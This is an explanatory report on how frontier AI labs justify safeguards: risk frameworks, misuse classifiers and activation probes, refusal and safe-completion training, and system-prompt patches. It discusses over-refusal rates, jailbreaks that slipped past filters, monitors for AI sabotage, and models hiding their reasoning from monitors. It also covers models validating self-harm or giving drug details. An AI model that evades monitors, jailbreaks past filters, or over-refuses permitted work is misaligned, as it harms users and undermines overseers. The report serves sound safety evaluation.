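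None of the four is about cyberattacks, even though Anthropic released Fable 5 with cybersecurity filters. Anthropic addresses cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with a California law. It says the framework also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. The framework sorts models into tiers of ability for each risk. OpenAI has a similar legal document, its Frontier Governance Framework, but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions.

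Anthropic presents its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to describe its models' dangerous abilities, the safeguards and how effective they are, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model without waiting for the next report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of sabotage by AI systems on eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is that, if a model did have severe hidden faults in its goals, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The assessment also includes a section on its limitations and a review written by Claude, Anthropic's model. This is close to a safety case, and a reader can dispute each step, but Anthropic's policy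 doesn't specify how likely prevention must be before the company may proceed.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating research and the report's public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their disagreements but can't veto a release.

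Applying the research threshold takes a lot of judgment, even though the policy includes a number. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double the normal rate, if the speedup plausibly owes much to automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the report's own figures implied 1.97, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

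In an amended filing to investors on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, and relying on forecasts makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waits for proof may act too late. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

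Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several safeguards, whatever its competitors do. It must log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. It must also become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic announced in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had reached a similar goal for its chemical and biological weapons filters on October 6, almost three months early. This is one of the few parts of the policy that a company can clearly pass or fail, although Anthropic wrote the assessment itself.

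### Exceptions for competitors with weaker safeguards

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it may "adjust" its own safety requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). To do so, it must confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other lab's.

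The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. It relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. But several labs can reason this way at once. If every lab stays slightly safer than the least careful one, each can truthfully say that it adds little risk, while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI's public announcement would at least let others see this happening.

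Anthropic can also use marginal risk to justify a release. If it does so while judging that the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves.

Anthropic also promises, in two situations, to delay a model that crosses the threshold for automating research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. But if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, Anthropic makes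 no promise to delay. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. When it announced the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels, and that its risk assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

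The evidence takes the form of a written argument called a safety case. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, says that an internal governance body must approve the safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly.

This rule's effect depends on what the company considers a broad release. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in 2025 as an early version rather than a full release. A lab that treats such versions as limited releases could offer the public a model before the approval is due.

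Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version an improvement overall, partly because it added another set of capability levels to track and a stricter security standard. But it called the governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind says that security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them, which resembles Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment.

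### Numeric pass marks

Of the four companies, only xAI has set a numerical limit on how often a safeguard may fail. Its August 2025 framework required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" (questions on forbidden subjects). It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

Comparing these limits with test results makes it easy to see when xAI misses one. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and said its MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. The critic objected that the framework made no exception for coding models. Grok 4.1 met the MASK limit even though it lied in almost half of the test cases, so the limit is too weak to show that a model is honest.

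The limit on restricted questions has a different weakness. AI Lab Watch, the site behind the critique, noted that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applies to plain questions or to jailbreak attempts. The distinction matters because a 5% answer rate could be a reasonable result against skilled attackers but a poor one against people who simply ask. It also matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts are not independent, since a question that fails once may keep failing, while a successful jailbreak may work repeatedly.

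xAI published a newer framework on June 30, 2026. In it, xAI (2026) sorts the behavior it tests into potential for abuse, such as weakness to jailbreaks, worrying tendencies, such as deceiving users, and dual-use abilities.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave decision-makers to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Both companies specify which documents the decision-makers must have, but not what result a safeguard must achieve. This has some advantages, because a fixed threshold can become outdated as attacks improve, and a company might train its safeguards to do well on the one test that counts. But it also means outsiders can rarely show that either company has broken its own rule.

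Anthropic mostly relies on judgment too, but it has set a minimum for one safeguard. For chemical and biological weapons, its classifiers must be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filter it presented in early 2025. In principle, anyone with access could compare the old and new filters' miss rates on the same attacks, but the policy doesn't name a test. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it published no miss rate, so the public couldn't check whether the new filter met the minimum.

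## What must a filter show before it runs on live traffic?

The initial Constitutional Classifiers, now the minimum under Anthropic's policy, have an unusually full public record. Anthropic published results for an unusable prototype, two improved versions, and the system that replaced them in 2026.

### From prototype to usable filter

The constitution in the name is a list of rules that separate permitted from forbidden content. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic had a language model without refusal training write example requests and answers for the rules, and translated and reworded them to add variety. Anthropic then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and can stop it partway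 through.

Scoring every token lets users start reading immediately instead of waiting for a check of the finished answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper treats this as a condition for practical use, along with few false positives and a "reasonable" amount of computing.

The prototype filter refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic had designed it to resist attack above all else, and it refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, its chat service. The developers added many more kinds of harmless request to the constitution, adjusted the thresholds, made the training data more varied and switched to a smaller underlying model. One improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic. Another, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and required 23.7% more compute.

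These results come from different versions of the filter. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which was too strict to release. The version with the 0.38-point increase faced only automated attacks in the paper. Anthropic partly addressed this lack of human testing in February 2025 with a week-long public trial of a chemical weapons filter, and confirmed one universal jailbreak.

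The 0.38-point figure is also imprecise. It represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. The margin of error is wide enough to include both no increase and an increase of about 0.76 points. The sample was large enough to show that Anthropic had fixed the 44% problem, but too small to predict how many users the filter would frustrate.

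Anthropic set limits on false positives, then chose the filter thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. It measured false positives on WildChat and on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The filter could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and it could wrongly refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single questions.

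### The 2026 design

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past the two-classifier design because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation. They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then rechecks the whole exchange as the model writes its answer. In red-teaming, this more than halved the rate of serious failures. But it used 50% more compute than the older filter because a larger model checked the answers.

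Two-stage filtering reduces the computation needed by having a small classifier screen every request and a larger one check only the requests it flags. Because a flag from the small classifier doesn't block the request, its threshold can be low enough to catch nearly every attack, even if it also flags many harmless requests.

Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small one uses about a third as much and checks everything, while the larger one checks only the 10% or so that the small one flags. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, less than half the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. In practice, the new system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but much of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software.

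In this example, the small classifier uses 0.33/0.43, or about 77%, of the remaining compute, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. To save much more, they had to reduce the compute used by the first stage, so they replaced the small classifier with a probe.

At each token, a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

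p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are what the probe learns in training, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *h*, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

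A simple probe like this raises false alarms because one odd token can produce a high score, so the developers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training. Their training labels also described whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may start with an ordinary question. Standard training would penalize the probe for scoring that question as harmless. The developers therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, which let the probe give the opening a low score and raise the score once the harmful part began.

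On recorded jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block anyone by itself. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

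### Comparing the versions

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older filter = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter: separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
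| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in how much computing the filter needs. If the older filter still added about 23.7% to computing, the final system would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives a similar figure of about 1%.

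The evidence on security is weaker because the vulnerability counts are small. Even if the final system were no stronger than the two-stage version without a probe, red-teamers would have about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

How much the final system reduces refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals with an earlier chemical weapons filter on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic, which would make the drop about 32%. The final system also refused more traffic than the two-stage version without a probe, so Anthropic seems to have accepted slightly more refusals in return for an eightfold reduction in compute.

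### Why Anthropic used shadow deployment

Setting a filter's threshold on public data doesn't show how many real users it will block. The developers set both the older filter and the exchange classifier to the same false positive rate, refusing 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's traffic, the older filter refused 0.073%, nearly twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

Anthropic measured the final system's flag rate through shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have meant refusing about 110 times as many exchanges as blocking only what the full system flagged.

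A month of live traffic is much better evidence than 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic could collect it without refusing anyone. But shadow deployment measures only how often the filter would act. It doesn't show which flagged exchanges were real attacks or which attacks the filter missed. It also can't show how attackers would respond to being blocked, because nobody is blocked. Red-teaming has to supply that evidence.

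Both kinds of test can miss faults in the surrounding software. During red-teaming of the prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let people read up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that developers have to test the complete system, since even a perfect classifier is useless if the software doesn't act on its decision. They also recommended regular human red-teaming. In September 2026, Anthropic was still running bug bounties that paid outsiders for successful attacks on its biological weapons filters.

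### What a flag rate means when attacks are rare

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are nearly the same if harmful requests are rare, but then almost everyone the filter blocks has made a harmless request.

Suppose users have 10 million exchanges with a model, 100 of them are harmful, and the filter catches 90 of those. The 100 and the 90 are illustrative assumptions. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the filter blocks 5,000 exchanges. Only 90 of these are harmful, so the other 4,910, or about 98%, are harmless.

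The same assumptions give these results for three of the rates that Anthropic has published, if the 0.38-point increase is treated as a share of exchanges:

| Flag rate | Exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 4,910 | 98.2% |
| 0.073% | 7,300 | 7,210 | 98.8% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 37,910 | 99.8% |

The share of blocks that are mistaken barely changes between the first row and the last, even though the filter in the first row blocks 33,000 fewer harmless exchanges. The number of harmless exchanges blocked is therefore more useful than that share for deciding whether to release a filter. For half the blocks to be correct in this example, the filter could flag only 180 exchanges, a rate of 0.0018%. Few developers would give up much protection to reach that rate, since a mistaken block usually deprives a user of one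 answer, while a missed harmful exchange could contribute to a weapon.

The share of flags that are wrong matters more when the company decides how to respond to a flag. Refusing an answer or handing the request to a weaker model may be reasonable when 98% of flags are wrong, but banning the account would not be. Companies therefore have good reason to look for repeated flags before they act against a user.

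The share of blocks that are mistakes depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1,000 exchanges were harmful and the filter caught 900 of them, 82% of its 5,000 blocks would be mistakes. The share could be lower still during a wave of attacks, so a filter can look more or less accurate from one week to the next without any change in its quality.

Scientists may face most of the mistaken blocks. If 1% of the 10 million exchanges concern biology or chemistry, and all the mistakes occur in those 100,000 exchanges, people working in these fields would lose about 1 answer in 20. In Anthropic's 2025 paper, the filter's false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions. A company that wants to protect scientists' access therefore needs a separate limit on how often the filter wrongly blocks their requests.

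### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced a similar problem in cybersecurity, where a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash for harmful requests. The probes cover only what the user sends, not the model's answer. The work informed probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

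Google DeepMind gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total, whereas Anthropic set limits on false alarms. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. The developers would accept a rise of up to 10 percentage points in misses on one kind of attack to avoid a rise of 1 point in false alarms on one kind of ordinary request. They justify this by saying that attacks are rare. Because false alarms on security questions have a low weight, security professionals will probably be blocked by mistake more often than other users.

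Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of input missing from their training data. Very long prompts caused the worst failures. A common type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed about 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in long prompts, which averaged around 900,000 tokens. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores, so that a short harmful passage stands out in a very long prompt. Their chosen probe missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

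Elsewhere, that probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten to disguise them. At a rate of 0.7%, a filter would block 70,000 of the 10 million exchanges in the earlier example.

As at Anthropic, a second stage helped. The probe decided the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain ones. Together they made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which always passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, Google DeepMind's can block a request by itself when its score is high enough.

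Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense, but Google still deployed probes. Anthropic presented more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming as central evidence for its final system. The different standards may be justified if the filters serve different purposes. A probe that takes little compute and stops careless attackers is worth adding to other safeguards. But when a company relies on a filter to make a dangerous model safe enough to release, the filter also has to stop skilled attackers.

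### Probes for agents

These tests mostly used chatbot conversations. Agents produce much longer records, in which a harmless request may lead to a harmful action many steps later. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) presents a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe carries information forward from token to token, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one.

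The researchers divided each record into chunks, such as one request or action, and had a language model label each chunk separately. This let them test whether the probe's score rises for a harmful request, falls if the model refuses, and rises again if the model later starts to help. A filter whose score stays high after a refusal could block the refusal along with the request.

With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless records, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text instead, caught 72.7%. With an additional processor, the probe slowed the system's output by only 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

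Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Replays probably overstate the protection, because the attackers had adapted their methods to Beam, not to the probe. The estimate also counts an attack as blocked if the probe flags it by the end of the response, when some of the harmful text may already have reached the user.

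These filters can't be meaningfully ranked by false positive rate because each rate describes different data. Anthropic's 0.05% covers all live exchanges, Google DeepMind's 0.7% covers selected coding requests, and Reflection AI's 5% covers long records that its researchers chose for their difficulty. All three developers control false positives before comparing how many attacks their filters catch, and all three account for the computing power their filters use. But they have no common test set, and none has published a miss rate for live traffic, which would require finding the attacks that the filter failed to flag.

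### OpenAI's filters and monitors

OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages, but its first stage looks for a topic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is probably easier to check, since people can usually agree on whether a conversation is about biology. But it sends every ordinary biology question to the second stage, so the second stage's false positives largely determine how well the system works for biologists.

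OpenAI publishes the share of difficult cases that its filters catch but no minimum they must meet, so readers can't tell how close the filters came to failing.

Monitors for the model's own misconduct are harder to evaluate than misuse filters because developers have far fewer real examples of a model deliberately evading its instructions than of users asking for dangerous help. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Probes run first, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and further automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds. OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. These tests resemble those for a misuse filter, but simulated cases can make up for the shortage of real examples only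 if they resemble real misconduct.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can become less reliable when the company updates the model, because the new version may write out less of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that a reasoning monitor will work on the next.

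Probes avoid this problem because they use the model's activations, but they need new evidence for each model. A probe's learned weights apply to one model's activations, so developers have to retrain and retest the probe when they replace that model.

Lindsey leads work at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His team is now focusing on research that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Some of its tools translate a model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses these tools in production monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

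The probes in Anthropic's misuse filter are further along, probably because they do a narrower job. Each probe scores one kind of harm, and developers can check its scores against thousands of labeled examples. A tool that describes a model's activations in words can reveal problems that nobody thought to label, but developers have no independent record of the model's internal reasoning to check the description against. Such a tool can still be useful for alerting staff, who can look for other evidence before they act. Before letting it block users automatically, a company would need to measure its false positives and misses, as Anthropic did for its misuse filter.

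## What is asked of refusal training, data filtering and unlearning?

Anthropic could test its filter in shadow deployment because the filter is separate from the model. Refusal training, data filtering and unlearning change the model itself, so a developer can't run them silently on live traffic or switch one off to see its effect. Measuring that effect properly requires two models that differ only in the safeguard. Training such a pair is expensive, so system cards usually compare a new model with its predecessors, although those differ in many other ways.

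### Testing refusals in pairs

In refusal training, a developer gives the model harmful and harmless requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones and answering the rest. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, so developers also test models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

Anthropic runs both tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In June 2026, Fable 5 handled 96.94% of the harmful requests safely and refused 0.01% of the harmless ones. In September, Anthropic reported 94.67% and 0% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%, while over-refusal had almost no room to improve. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers on and Fable 5.1 with them off, but this probably doesn't explain the drop in safety, because Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without those classifiers,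 scored 97.09% on the harmful requests.

Fable 5.1 also did worse than Claude Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released just before it, mostly on questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly and failed many answers that discouraged drug use, so 5.3% isn't a rate of serious harm. A needle exchange worker might consider some of the failed answers good. Anthropic called the results mixed and released the model.

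Scores are lower when the model works as an agent. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its coding tool, Claude Code, on 61 malicious requests, ten times each, without the extra safeguards that users may encounter. The model refused 90.3% of them and helped with 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate or dual-use security tasks. Opus 5 helped with more of those tasks, 99.7%, but refused only 83.6% of the malicious requests. The choice between the two models depends on how much a developer expects its other safeguards to catch.

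Testers need access to a model without its filters because the filters can hide faults in the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a fault in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on November 17, 2026. With its biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests in the same kind of test. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused with the production safeguards on, so a test of the finished product would have missed the fault.

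SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task, and SecureBio finished its report on November 13. The perfect score is limited evidence because it came so soon after a complaint about that one task, and OpenAI may have fixed the task without addressing similar requests. Still, the test worked as a release test should, because it found a missing layer of safeguards while there was time to restore it.

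### From refusals to safe completions

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to respond to risky requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the reason with an example about fireworks. The older model o3 fully answered a request for technical details of an ignition system when it read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same details. Refusal training had taught o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, which a user can change by rewording the question.

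OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines this behavior. One automated grader scores the answer's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is their product:

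r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question is fully helpful but seriously breaks the policy, so its safety score is 0.1 and its reward is 0.1. A bare refusal is completely safe but nearly useless, so its reward might also be 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, so training makes answers like it more common.

The product doesn't enforce a strict limit, however. In the same example, a fully helpful answer that scored 0.8 for safety because of a minor violation would earn more than the safe overview. Whether this happens depends on how harshly the grader scores small violations. The formula gives a model some incentive to accept minor violations while avoiding serious ones.

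OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match, so an answer now breaks the policy if it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, the model may describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but it may not give instructions. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should withhold even general information that it would give to someone else.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two matched models. Both resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and had the same design, data and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. The researchers gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

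The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, so a model that adds a warning and a safer suggestion gains a point or two without helping the user do what they asked.

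The one small regression was on malicious prompts about illegal activity, where the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. Among unsafe answers overall, they found a shift toward milder harm, as one would expect from the reward formula.

Of the two released models, GPT-5's reasoning model was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These gaps are larger than in the matched pair, but GPT-5 was also a more capable model with different training data, so safe completions can't explain the whole difference. In the matched pair, safe-completion training left safety on the biology prompts unchanged and raised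 helpfulness by about half a point.

Since automated graders both trained and tested these models, OpenAI also recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts. They judged safety without seeing the company's policy. For the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe and 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that people prefer the new style and that it doesn't make ordinary use more dangerous.

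The evidence is weaker for determined misuse. The prompts came from everyday ChatGPT traffic, and the graders judged each answer separately. An attacker could ask for several partial answers, each acceptable by itself, and combine them. Partial answers also leave more room for mistakes than refusals do, as Fable 5.1's answers about drugs show.

OpenAI still uses safe completions. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra has a chapter on them that covers difficult prompts, users under 18 and agents. Other researchers want to make firm refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's activations as it writes, so that it adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to its refusal.

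### Patching behavior with a system prompt

A company can change a finished model's behavior without retraining it by rewriting its system prompt. This was OpenAI's first response to the complaints about GPT-4o, and Anthropic relied on it for Fable 5 when the model did badly in tests on suicide and self-harm.

The problem barely appeared in single-message tests, where Fable 5 answered 99.34% of risky requests safely and refused none of the harmless ones. In longer tests, another Claude model plays a user whose personality, goals and tactics are described by Anthropic's policy experts. Fable 5 passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. Without a system prompt, it passed in 58% of conversations, compared with 70% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

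The margins of error were about 14 points, roughly what a test of 50 conversations would give, so chance alone could explain the drop. But the experts who read the conversations also thought the underlying model handled this subject slightly worse than its predecessor. It more often suggested physical substitutes for self-harm, which are clinically contested, and told users they had conditions they hadn't mentioned. It also sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope, about as often as Mythos Preview had.

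Before the release, Anthropic added instructions about these behaviors to the system prompt of its own apps. With the new prompt, Fable 5 passed 96% of the conversations. The improvement is too large to be chance, but it can't all be credited to the new instructions, because the comparison is between the complete new prompt and no prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 had also improved, from 61% to 85%, with the prompt its users received. Measuring the effect of the new instructions would require testing Fable 5 with the old prompt as well.

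In the experts' review, the new instructions made the suggested substitutes and unprompted diagnoses less common. They only partly stopped the model from validating users' reluctance to seek help, and they had less effect on its claims that self-harm works. Anthropic concluded that fixing those claims might need a change in training.

Fable 5.1 followed less than three months later. Without a system prompt, it passed 60% of the self-harm conversations, barely more than Fable 5. It suggested substitutes less often. Its answers still tended to imply that self-harm could bring relief, but those same answers always discouraged it. Anthropic revised the system prompt again, which again only partly solved the problem.

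The same thing happened with drugs. Anthropic had used Fable 5's system prompt to tell it to withhold doses and drug combinations even when a user framed the question as harm reduction, and said that building this distinction into training was a priority. Drug questions then became the main reason for Fable 5.1's lower score on harmful requests. A system prompt fix that works may make retraining less urgent, because the product most people use already scores well.

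These are Fable 5.1's results with and without the system prompt of Anthropic's apps:

| Test | No system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Election conversations handled appropriately | 90% | 88% |

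The prompt cut unsafe answers to single requests by a factor of about 11, but it also led to refusals of about 1 in 300 harmless requests. It made no clear difference on elections, where the gap between the two scores was well within the margin of error.

The left-hand column matters because outside developers who build products on Claude don't get Anthropic's system prompt. Anthropic encourages them to write similar safeguards, so protection for someone in distress depends on which company's app they use. For example, Anthropic's prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, but without it the model may still recommend one that has closed. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies, which is why outsiders can see how much difference the prompt makes.

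A patch needs less evidence than retraining in one respect, because it leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and the company can quickly reverse it if it causes trouble. Retraining can disturb behavior that nobody meant to change, so the model's other behavior has to be tested again. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI deployed a mental health update that changed ChatGPT's default model. It published the safety comparison with an August version on October 27, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so users had the update for more than three weeks before outsiders could read the results.

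### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training and system prompts influence how a model uses its knowledge, while data filtering is meant to keep it from gaining some of that knowledge. A developer runs a classifier over the training text, removes the documents it flags, and trains the model on the rest.

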